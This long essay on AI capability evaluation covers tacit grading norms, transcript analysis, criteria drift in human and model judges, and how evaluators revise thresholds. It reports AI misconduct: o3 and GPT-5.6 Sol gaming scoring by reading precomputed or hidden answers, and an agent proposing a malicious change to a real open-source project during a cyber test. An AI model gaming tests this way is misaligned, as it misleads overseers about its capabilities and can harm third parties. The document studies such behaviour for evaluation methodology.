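Philosophers dispute the boundaries of tacit knowledge. *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) questions the name and definition of relational tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2012) objects that Collins confuses a process with people's knowledge of it, and traces the error to a misunderstanding of Ludwig Wittgenstein. For example, a beginner who read a scientist's explanation of how the nervous system keeps a cyclist upright would still fall off. Similarly, a program might learn to predict which transcripts an expert will flag without giving anyone a norm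 they could apply themselves.

### Why no rule covers every case

If most tacit norms are relational, evaluators could perhaps solve the problem by spending a few months writing everything down. Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules suggest a limit to this. The argument has four premises:

1. People state a rule in a finite number of words and examples, but they have to apply it to cases that nobody thought of when writing it.
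2. To apply it to a new case, someone has to decide whether the case falls under the rule's terms.
3. A second rule can guide that decision, but it has terms of its own, and someone has to decide how those apply.
4. Nobody can work through an endless series of rules, yet people do apply rules, usually without difficulty.

No rule states all the conditions for its own application. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to add 2 and does so correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, believing he is carrying on in the same way. His teacher can give him another instruction, but the pupil can misunderstand that too. At some point, therefore, people must apply a rule without consulting another one, relying on their training and on a practice they share with others.

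The invented developer had a rule that staff should discard and repeat runs spoiled by faulty equipment. The rule clearly covers a crashed login server. It is less clear whether it covers a server that took 40 seconds to respond, leading the model to give up, because real attackers encounter slow servers too. The developer could count any response slower than 30 seconds as a fault, but staff would then have to decide whether this applies when the model itself caused the delay by flooding the server with requests.

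This argument is easy to overstate. It also applies to chess, where players rarely disagree about whether a move is legal. Each additional rule can settle some cases, and the ones left over may be rare. More judgement is needed when cases are more varied, and AI agents produce very varied cases because they can take thousands of steps and find shortcuts their testers never imagined.

### Judgements that evaluators leave unwritten

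Some of the best examples come from UK AISI, whose staff reviewed 6,390 transcripts of their own cyber tests. Nine models from two unnamed developers had each attempted 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, ten times per puzzle.

Evaluators have no written rule for judging when they have done enough to elicit a model's capabilities. For models that can reason at length before acting, the evaluators set reasoning to "high" and allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens per message, but one developer's models used hardly any. On a checklist, the evaluators might have correctly recorded that they had turned reasoning up, even though those models were not reasoning at length.

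Extra effort may not lead to an obvious stopping point either. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the performance of cyber agents rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens they use, so each tenfold increase in the token budget improves performance by about as much as the last. An evaluator might stop because the money has run out, or because further gains would no longer change the decision. The second is a much better reason, but readers cannot tell which one applied if the report gives only the final budget.

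Evaluators also have to decide whether a refusal counts as inability. One of UK AISI's models, which the staff labelled B4, kept entering variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" into the tool for submitting answers. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The staff found that B4 had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. Those attempts were all failures under the ordinary pass rate, but the staff could not say whether B4 was able to solve the puzzles.

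How an evaluator counts refusals can change a model's score. Suppose a model solves 28 puzzles in 100 attempts and refuses 30 times. Its success rate is 28% if the evaluator counts refusals as failures and 40% if the evaluator excludes them. Excluding them assumes that the model would have done equally well on the puzzles it refused, which may be false if it refuses the hardest or most dangerous ones. If the purpose is to test the model's safeguards, the 30 refusals are good results.

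Other models gave up without refusing. They asked the user for help, summarised their progress or announced that the task was impossible. One wrote a long farewell that began "My dearest friend". UK AISI calls these "eventual soft refusals", but it is not obvious that they are refusals. Perseverance is arguably part of the ability to hack a network, so a model that gives up early may be less capable. But a slightly different prompt might have kept it working.

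A third judgement is which oddities in the transcripts to investigate. UK AISI's staff noticed that about 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and by investigating these they learned how widespread the refusals were. They also looked for transcripts with fewer than two messages from the model, which would have meant a lucky guess or a broken grader, and found none. Both checks are easy to automate once someone has thought of them.

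Some unusual behaviour matters for reasons unrelated to the score. During a cyber evaluation in 2026, UK AISI staff reviewed an agent's activity after an alert and found that it had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub. They stopped all related evaluations and searched 122 runs for similar behaviour, using automated scanning and manual analysis by experts. A grader who checked only whether the agent had completed its task could have missed the incident.

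### What red-teamers told interviewers

Red-teamers try to provoke an AI system into harmful behaviour so that its developer can fix the problem before someone exploits it. Two recent interview studies describe how red-teamers make some of their judgements.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse datasets of adversarial prompts. Practitioners' academic backgrounds affected whether they treated red-teaming as exploration, looking for new kinds of failure, or as classification, sorting outputs into known categories. Some wrote their prompts from scratch, while others adapted existing datasets or collected real conversations. The researchers concluded that practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. For instance, a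 prompt that looks harmless on its own may be one step in a longer conversation that ends badly.

A comparison of four widely used datasets found that each defines harm differently. HH-RLHF relies on people's preferences between outputs, and AdvBench on whether an output violates the model's safety constraints. BeaverTails relates harm to whether attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeed, whereas HarmBench uses a standard list of categories such as violence and self-harm. An evaluator who uses one of these datasets adopts its creators' judgement about what harm is, perhaps without noticing that it is a judgement.

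For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) conducted 17 interviews in China with red-teamers, content moderators, product managers and others close to the work. They found that organisations marginalised some of their more vulnerable red-teamers, and that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. They attribute these problems partly to organisational resistance and inertia. This suggests another reason know-how stays unwritten. If a junior tester notices a problem that nobody with authority wants to hear about, it is unlikely to reach the next version of the testing procedure.

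Neither study is strong evidence about expert evaluators of dangerous capabilities. Of the 17 people Ren and colleagues interviewed, more than half had under a year's experience of red-teaming, and the average age was 26. Five were university researchers and two worked on government projects as interns or outside experts, though the published breakdown by employer covers only 15 people. Ren and colleagues recruited through social networks and personal referrals, so their participants may be more alike than red-teamers in general. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose people who work on datasets, which is only part of an evaluator's job.

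In interviews, people can report only the know-how that they can put into words. Researchers who want to learn the rest would have to watch evaluators grade the same transcripts and ask them about each disagreement.

### How reading transcripts became a written method

Transcript reading began as a practice among careful evaluators, and several organisations turned it into a published method over about a year. In *Beyond Pass/Fail*, a conference talk in July 2025, Ududec described how UK AISI searched transcripts for faulty tasks and for changes in what agents can do. UK AISI's study of the 6,390 transcripts followed in October.

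Its staff first read a sample of failed attempts at ten puzzles. They noted any signs of a bug or too little elicitation, then measured how common each sign was across the transcripts. They counted messages and tool calls, searched for phrases, and used a language model to check messages for statements such as a claim that the task was impossible. The model's answers were more reliable when it was given one message at a time rather than a whole transcript.

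Checking ten failed attempts by each of the nine models cost about £30 per statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost roughly £2,100 per statement, which is modest for a government institute but adds up quickly if evaluators have dozens of questions. The staff spot-checked the model's answers and acknowledged that a statistical check would have been better.

They also acknowledged that the manual reading needed a tighter written protocol, including a definition of an "issue". They suggested defining it either as anything that affects the claims one can make about a model's capability, or as a "spurious failure", meaning one that would disappear with slightly more elicitation. The second definition brings back the question of how much elicitation is enough, because someone has to decide what "slightly" means.

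UK AISI recommended that evaluators publish the results of such checks, but its own summary for a wider audience, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, loses some of the details. The summary mentions one agent that refused in 10% of attempts and another that triggered its provider's policy detector in 30%. In the full study, both figures (10% and 31%) are for the same model, B5. The summary also omits B4's refusals, which the full study calls "a serious fault in our results".

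In December 2025, CAISI published an account of models cheating in its evaluations. It returned to the subject in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. UK AISI worked with the company Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, an open-source program for searching transcripts. It also helped write *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), which sets out a procedure for using Inspect Scout. The first step is to decide what the analysis is for, such as checking whether an agent can solve a puzzle or whether the test worked as intended.

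In May 2026, Kirgis and colleagues went further and argued that no evaluation of an AI agent is credible without this kind of analysis. The group included staff from UK AISI, Apollo Research and Transluce as well as Princeton, so many of the people writing the norm already practised it. They tested their argument on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and must follow a policy document.

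The benchmark's usual score rewards consistency. If an agent makes $n_i$ attempts at task $i$ and succeeds in $c_i$ of them, an estimate of the chance that $k$ attempts would all succeed, averaged over $T$ tasks, is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n_i}{k}}$$

With five attempts and $k=5$, a task adds to the score only if the agent succeeds every time.

The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. Either pattern suggests that the task might be broken. They then used two models to judge from the transcripts whether the agent should have passed, and checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the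 average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Removing tasks that agents fail raises their average score whether or not the tasks are faulty, so the increase calls for some caution. The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the removed tasks. A hard but fair task would have attracted the same initial suspicion, so the result depends heavily on the manual check. Another group had independently found many of the same faults, which makes the result somewhat more credible.

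On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. The transcripts also showed that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were similar.

One of the three objections Kirgis and colleagues consider is that better benchmarks would make transcript reading unnecessary. They reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, which is Wittgenstein's first premise applied to software. Another objection is that a success counts however the agent achieved it. That may be true in deployment, but a test is supposed to predict performance elsewhere, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test may not recur.

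The remaining objection is that model judges need rubrics and must themselves be evaluated, which could go on forever. Kirgis and colleagues answer that finding a particular behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so an imperfect model can still be a useful judge. This makes errors less common but does not end the chain of evaluation, which in their method stops with people. Evaluators read examples, turn a vague question into precise conditions, and compare the judge's labels with human annotators' labels, preferably on transcripts they did not use to write the conditions. The quality of the written rubric therefore depends on the annotators' unwritten judgement.

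They think the practice is not yet standard because it takes time and money and evaluators face few consequences for skipping it. They also propose a public register of known faults in each benchmark, because much of what people have learned is scattered across blog posts, papers and social media.

### METR and the scoring of cheating

Evaluators have also had to write down how to score a model that cheats, which they had less need to do for human test-takers. When METR paid people to attempt its tasks and rewarded high scores, it learned of only one person who had exploited a task in the way models do. The human testers apparently shared an understanding of what counted as a fair attempt, as one would expect from Collins's account of collective knowledge.

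OpenAI's model o3 could evidently state a norm without following it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, asked to write a fast program, instead found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already calculated. When METR asked o3 whether such a plan matched the user's intentions, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference on one task.

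METR found that deciding what counted as cheating was "surprisingly ambiguous". In one task about a coding contest, the agent often wrongly assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as cheating because training might have instilled the habit, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether trying to read answers that do not exist is cheating. In another task, models used forbidden operations. METR could not tell whether they had broken the rule deliberately or forgotten it, and left that task out of the count.

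Cases of cheating were also hard to find. METR compared two methods on an older model, one that looked for unusually high scores and another that used a language model to read the runs. Together they found five cases, but only two turned up under both methods. Some cases were obvious because the model had announced its plan. Others required a reader who knew the task well enough to tell a clever solution from a trick.

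METR said in a footnote that it regularly excluded successful cheating from its reported results, which could mean either scoring those runs as failures or removing them altogether. The choice makes little difference when few runs are affected. METR had found o3 cheating in only 0.7% of runs on its largest set of tasks, but the rate was more than 43 times higher on a set of harder research tasks.

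A year later, the choice made an enormous difference. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by estimating its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR published the estimate under three scoring rules:

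| How METR scored runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Removed from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can affect a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and passes by cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator removes those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon depends on where success falls to 50%, so the same ten runs could put this task above the model's horizon, exactly on it or below it.

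Each rule assumes something about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Scoring cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed. This prevents a developer from taking credit for a trick, but it is the less cautious choice in a safety evaluation, because a model that could have solved the task honestly looks less capable than it is. Removing the runs assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Removing them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the upper limit was equal to more than five years of full-time work. Scoring cheating as success measures a mixture of engineering skill and skill at finding holes in the test, though the second skill is also relevant to someone worried about hacking.

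METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models at software and research tasks and did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. That judgement may well be right, but METR published no rule for combining the trend with the scores, so a reader cannot repeat the reasoning as easily as the arithmetic. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. According to METR, both organisations understood this as a check for confidential information, and the review did not change METR's conclusions.

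METR has now written down its scoring rule and defined cheating: a model cheats when it raises its score by exploiting bugs or using disallowed strategies, "rather than solving the task within the expected evaluation constraints". Another evaluator could easily adopt this definition but would still need to know what METR's staff expect. The coding contest suggests that even people who know the task well can find it hard to settle what is expected.

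## Criteria that shift while evaluators are grading

Criteria drift is an unannounced change in what graders count as good, bad or dangerous, often caused by the outputs they are grading. For example, METR staff's expectations of a fair attempt can change while their written definition of cheating stays the same.

Shifting criteria are easy to confuse with other causes of changed verdicts. If a team flags fewer transcripts as dangerous in July than in January, the developer may have changed the model. The team can rule that out by grading the January transcripts again. Someone may also have revised the rules, but an announced revision has a date and a text that outsiders can look up. Graders also disagree at random, with each other and with their own earlier verdicts, because they are tired or a case is close. These disagreements should go in both directions about equally often, whereas graders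 whose criteria are shifting tend to change their minds in the same direction or about the same type of case.

### How grading changes the criteria

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues introduced the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching people use EvalGen, a tool the researchers had built. Companies whose products rely on language models often write automatic pass/fail checks for the outputs, either as code or as instructions to a model judge. EvalGen uses GPT-4 to suggest criteria, which the user can edit, and to write several candidate checks for each one. The user meanwhile marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

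Nine people who had built such products tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The standard task was to write checks for the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Six participants began with EvalGen's suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded some outputs before choosing any criteria.

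The participants worked out the criteria they needed for grading by doing the grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and they also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants, for example, had a rule that the extracted entities must be proper nouns. At first they failed any output that contained an exception, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to pass those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Another participant, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it", became unsure what the rule against hashtags was supposed to forbid after noticing that the model sometimes turned a hashtag such as "#Nike" into plain "Nike".

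The proper-noun rule became more lenient because the model kept breaking it. Similarly, a grader in a safety evaluation who has read hundreds of half-finished attack plans could come to regard only a complete plan as dangerous. One participant resisted such changes, and twice gave a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. This kept the grades comparable, but they no longer reflected the participant's opinion.

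The study is good evidence that criteria drift happens but weak evidence of how much it matters, because it involved nine people in one 40-minute session and nobody graded the whole set again later. Shankar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it is "impossible to completely determine evaluation criteria prior to human judging". A session that short cannot show whether more time would have settled the criteria, but they plausibly doubt it, comparing graders to courts, which keep meeting new cases.

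In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied how people set criteria before and after first seeing model outputs. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services, and gave the same tasks to five language models. For each of three scenarios, everyone first wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, such as a request for breakfast advice. They then saw three model answers to each prompt and could revise their criteria or add more.

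The experts drew their first criteria from professional knowledge. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar. None of the dietitians' initial criteria concerned whether an answer was easy to understand, but after seeing the answers they wrote an average of 4.2 criteria each on that theme. The criteria from experts, lay users and models also became more alike at this stage, because they all wrote about features of the answers. For example, after reading an answer that opened by stating that a cereal was a poor choice, one dietitian required answers to state this right away.

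Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of this is criteria drift and how much is overfitting, a machine learning term for fitting a sample so closely that the result does not work elsewhere. Each explanation seems to fit some of the new criteria. One dietitian added a ban on paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. The ban would be just as useful with other answers, and the dietitian might have written it earlier had they thought of the danger. A rule about sentence order, however, may only reflect a liking for one answer. Researchers could check by applying the new criteria to fresh answers from other models and seeing whether experts still endorse the verdicts, but the study did not test whether any of the criteria led to more reliable scores.

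### The same 100 transcripts, graded twice

Suppose the invented developer gives its model 100 requests for help with cyberattacks. Graders read each transcript and flag it if the model's help would be dangerous. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if graders flag more than 20% of the transcripts. In January they flag 30. In July the same graders apply the same written rule to the same transcripts and flag 18, including 16 of the 30 they flagged in January.

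| | Flagged in July | Not flagged in July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in January | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Not flagged in January | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The two gradings agree on 16 dangerous transcripts and 68 harmless ones, so raw agreement is 84%. This sounds high, but most transcripts are harmless by either grading, and graders who flagged transcripts at random would often agree too. If they flagged 30% at random in January and 18% at random in July, they would flag the same transcript both times with probability 0.30 × 0.18 and clear it both times with probability 0.70 × 0.82. The agreement expected by chance is the sum:

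$$p_e = 0.30 \times 0.18 + 0.70 \times 0.82 = 0.628$$

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with this chance level:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.628}{1 - 0.628} \approx 0.57$$

The top of the fraction is how much the graders' agreement exceeded chance, and the bottom is the most it could have. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These graders achieved 57% of the possible improvement over chance.

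Kappa does not show whether the graders drifted. Suppose they had flagged 24 transcripts each time, with 16 in common. There would again be 16 disagreements, eight in each direction, and kappa would be 0.56. That is almost the same kappa as before, although these graders would only have been inconsistent and the share of transcripts they flagged would not have changed.

To detect drift, the developer has to look at the direction of the disagreements. Fourteen transcripts went from dangerous to harmless and only two went the other way. If each of the 16 disagreements were equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

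$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{16}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{16} = \frac{2\,(1 + 16 + 120)}{65{,}536} \approx 0.004$$

The term $\binom{16}{k}$ counts the ways exactly $k$ of the 16 disagreements could go in the rarer direction. The sum covers $k$ = 0, 1 and 2, and is doubled because an equally uneven split towards strictness would have been just as surprising. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 240 times, so the graders have probably become more lenient.

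With a threshold of 20%, the model fails in January at 30% and passes in July at 18%, although nobody retrained it or ran it again. The test does not show which grading was right, and the graders may have been too strict in January.

### Evidence from people who grade twice

In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, then repeat the task months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but changed many of the labels, and the changes were not random. Because the study had only one reader, it can show that a careful expert's categories may shift, but not how common this is.

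Agreement between annotators also seems to fall when they label the same item further apart in time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), kappa was 0.98 for tweets labelled within a minute of each other and 33 points lower for tweets labelled more than a day apart. But the long gaps came mostly in later batches, when the annotators were under academic pressure, so the lower agreement may be due to overwork rather than shifting criteria.

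None of these studies followed human graders of safety evaluations over several months. They show that the invented team's shift could happen but provide little evidence of how large such shifts typically are.

### When the grader is a model

A model judge does not get bored or used to bad outputs, so using one can help a developer avoid drift, but only if the judge stays the same. NFHA worried about losing its judge altogether. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out that companies may also update a model without notice. Such an update in effect replaces the grader, and the criteria change as a result.

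Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 model judges on 2,377 student essays, though one judge became unavailable during the study. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same company, and in every pair severity (how harshly the judge tended to mark) differed by more than chance would explain. The largest shift was 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay about the same while severity changed. A change in agreement can therefore give some warning that a judge has changed, but it won't show whether the judge has become harsher or more lenient.

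A newer version of an LLM judge can be stricter or more lenient than the older one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that older and newer versions of three open models gave to the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma model was stricter on a specially built set of proposals, but the difference was much smaller, and possibly zero, on a wider set.

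The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It wrote a different, specific explanation for each, so a person who read only the explanations could have missed the problem.

The right correction for a change of judge depends on how the scores change. If the new judge marks everything five points lower, the evaluator can add the five points back. If the new judge ranks the proposals differently, adding points to every score won't restore the old order, and the evaluator has to score the old proposals again with the new judge. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the evaluator should not use it for that task.

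The wording of a judge's prompt can matter as much as the choice of judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them using 12 differently worded prompts that all defined harm in the same way. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that Sonnet judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. An engineer who tidied up the judge's instructions could therefore move a model across a 20% threshold without intending to change the standard.

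But most of the variation came from copyright requests, where the harmful share moved by up to 39.6 percentage points. It moved by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime, two categories that are closer to what dangerous capability evaluations measure. Zhang had no human labels, so the study cannot show which wording was best.

Model judges can also fail to change their standards when their users want them to. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found them broadly unlikely to change their verdicts when the definition of safety differed from the one they had learned in training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria for health conversations, which should have flipped every verdict. Only 16.8% flipped in the cases involving the model Gemma, and 32.2% in those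 involving LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so poor wording may explain some of the failures. Even so, a developer that publishes a stricter definition of safety should check that its judge applies it.

A judge's grades can stop matching what its users intend even when neither the judge nor its instructions have changed. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for any loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the humans' intended policy, including when the cases it receives change. For instance, a judge that graded simple phishing emails well may do badly on long agent transcripts. Adding more judges may not help, because judges can agree with each other while moving away from human judgement, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns.

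### Detecting drift, and the cost

The most direct remedy for shifting criteria is an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs that graders regrade at intervals. The hypothetical developer's 100 transcripts can serve as one. Because the transcripts don't change, a consistent shift in their grades must come from the graders or their instructions.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested the idea on model judges that monitor a stream of new outputs. When scores fall, the outputs may have got worse or the judge may have become harsher. To tell which, Li had the current judge regularly rescore human-labelled items (anchors) mixed in with the new outputs. In one test, Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five new items, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and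 one rescoring for every 20 new items, it detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

The invented team would have a similar problem with a small set. On 25 transcripts it might see about four disagreements, and even if all four went the same way, the two-sided p-value would be 0.125. Numerical scores carry more information than yes/no flags, which may be why Sunkavalli could detect four of the five shifts in severity with 20 essays. Detecting the smallest shift would have taken about 100 essays.

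Frequent checks make false alarms more likely unless the statistical test accounts for repeated checking. A team that makes 12 independent monthly checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing changes ($1 - 0.95^{12}$). Li found that a common test, repeated after every new anchor score, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which the judge had not changed. Li's method controls the error rate however often a team checks.

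An anchor set can also help to translate new grades into old ones. In July the graders flagged 16 of the 30 transcripts they had flagged in January (53.3%) and 2 of the other 70 (2.9%). If they flag a share $f$ of a new model's transcripts in July, the share they would have flagged in January is roughly

$$\frac{f - 0.029}{0.533 - 0.029}$$

Evaluators who flagged 15% of a new model's transcripts in July would have flagged about 24% of them in January, which is above the threshold. This assumes that the new transcripts contain a similar mix of clear and borderline cases. The estimate is also rough because it depends heavily on just 30 transcripts, so the true figure could easily be below 20%.

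Human graders may remember old transcripts and repeat their earlier verdicts, which would hide any drift. Blind regrading reduces this risk. The developer removes dates, model names and previous grades, then mixes the old transcripts with new ones. If each transcript takes half an hour, regrading 100 takes 50 hours that the graders could have spent on new models. Blinding may still fail if graders recognise the style of older models.

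Recorded reasons help to explain a shift once someone has found it. The graders in the invented example could write a sentence for each verdict and cite the passage that decided it. If most of the 14 transcripts they stopped flagging contained incomplete attack plans, the developer would know which part of its rule needed attention. Writing the reasons, at two minutes each, would add more than three hours to each round. The grades would still need checking, because people can make up reasons afterwards, and the Mistral judge's scores became almost useless even though it gave specific explanations.

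Anchor sets also go out of date. Transcripts from January contain none of the methods that models learned between then and July, so the developer should add new anchors while still grading some of the old ones. Li also acknowledges that the old human labels stop being a valid reference if people have good reason to change their standard.

### When drift is learning

If graders' standards drift because they have learned something, forcing them back to their earlier standard would make the evaluation worse. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled techniques of social influence in texts before and after a long annotation project. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was low, averaging 0.442 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, but the paper notes that perfect agreement would have ruled out any gain in competence. Agreement among experts rose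 slightly, from 0.383 before the project to 0.405 after it, while agreement among non-experts did not rise. This is only modest evidence of learning, because the increase is small and people can agree more without being more accurate.

The hypothetical graders might have learned between January and July that the exploits in some of the 14 transcripts do not work, which would mean they were wrong to flag those transcripts in January. Or they might have read so many attack plans that these ones no longer seemed alarming. The developer can tell which happened by running the exploits, or by asking experts who have seen neither set of grades to read the 14 transcripts. Experts are especially useful when the dispute is about how much help is dangerous, because running the code cannot settle that question.

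What graders learn while grading is worth keeping, but the developer should announce it as a revision to the criteria. A teacher who changes a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays should, in fairness, re-mark the earlier ones. Similarly, the developer in this invented example could write down the new rule, apply it to all 100 transcripts and publish the results under both the old and new rules. A developer whose model failed in January has an obvious motive to claim in July that its graders have learned something, so people with no stake in the release should review the 14 transcripts. At half an hour each, that would take one person about a day.

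## How published rules and thresholds are revised

When the hypothetical developer publishes its new grading rule, it revises its criteria openly but doesn't show that the new rule is better. People accuse an organisation of moving the goalposts when they think it changed a rule to escape a result it disliked, and an organisation can do this even when it announces the change publicly, with a date and a version number.

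Four checks help to tell a justified revision from a convenient one:

- Did the organisation announce the change, showing both the old and the new rule?
- Did it give a reason that does not depend on the result in hand?
- Did it rescore old results under the new rule?
- Did anyone outside the organisation review the change?

Suppose the invented model takes over the test network in two of ten attempts, which triggers stronger safeguards. The developer then notices that one takeover relied on a password an engineer had left on the network by mistake. It adopts a rule that staff must discard runs affected by such mistakes, and the count falls to one. The reason is sound, since a takeover that used a leaked password is weak evidence of the model's skill. But the developer looked for mistakes only in the two runs it wished had failed. If the rule applies regardless of the result, staff should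 inspect all ten runs. They may find that a crashed server caused some of the failures, in which case they have to repeat those runs.

An organisation can pass all four checks and still choose a threshold that exposes people to too much risk. It can also fail a check without acting in bad faith, for example because a model that needs rescoring has been withdrawn by its developer.

### METR's new tasks and its curve-fitting mistake

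METR changed its time horizon estimates twice in early 2026 for reasons unrelated to changes in the models. In January, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of those.

METR wanted more long tasks because the old set had too few to measure the newest models well. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval had been 4.4 times the estimate, and with the new tasks it was 2.3 times. This reason would have applied whichever way the estimates moved. They moved like this:

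| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

After METR changed its pool of tasks, the estimated time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, so progress looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR believes the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and calls this a natural result of changing the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the choice of tasks.

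METR rescored only 14 of the 33 models for which it had old estimates. It left out some because they were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. Others were no longer available or would have needed major changes to the harness.

METR had also switched harness, from its own Vivaria to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. To separate the effect of the new harness from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses. The estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. METR concluded that the harness explained a relatively small share of the overall change.

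The second change corrected a mistake. METR models the probability $p$ that an AI system completes a task that takes a person time $t$ as

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's program was supposed to choose the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best fitted the results. It also penalised large values of $\beta$, which made every curve too shallow.

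Rearranging the formula shows why this matters:

$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a strong model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.8 raises its time horizon from 8 hours to 11.3 hours. For a weak model that completes 20% of ten-minute tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from 2.5 minutes to 1.8. The mistake therefore overstated the abilities of strong models and understated those of weak ones.

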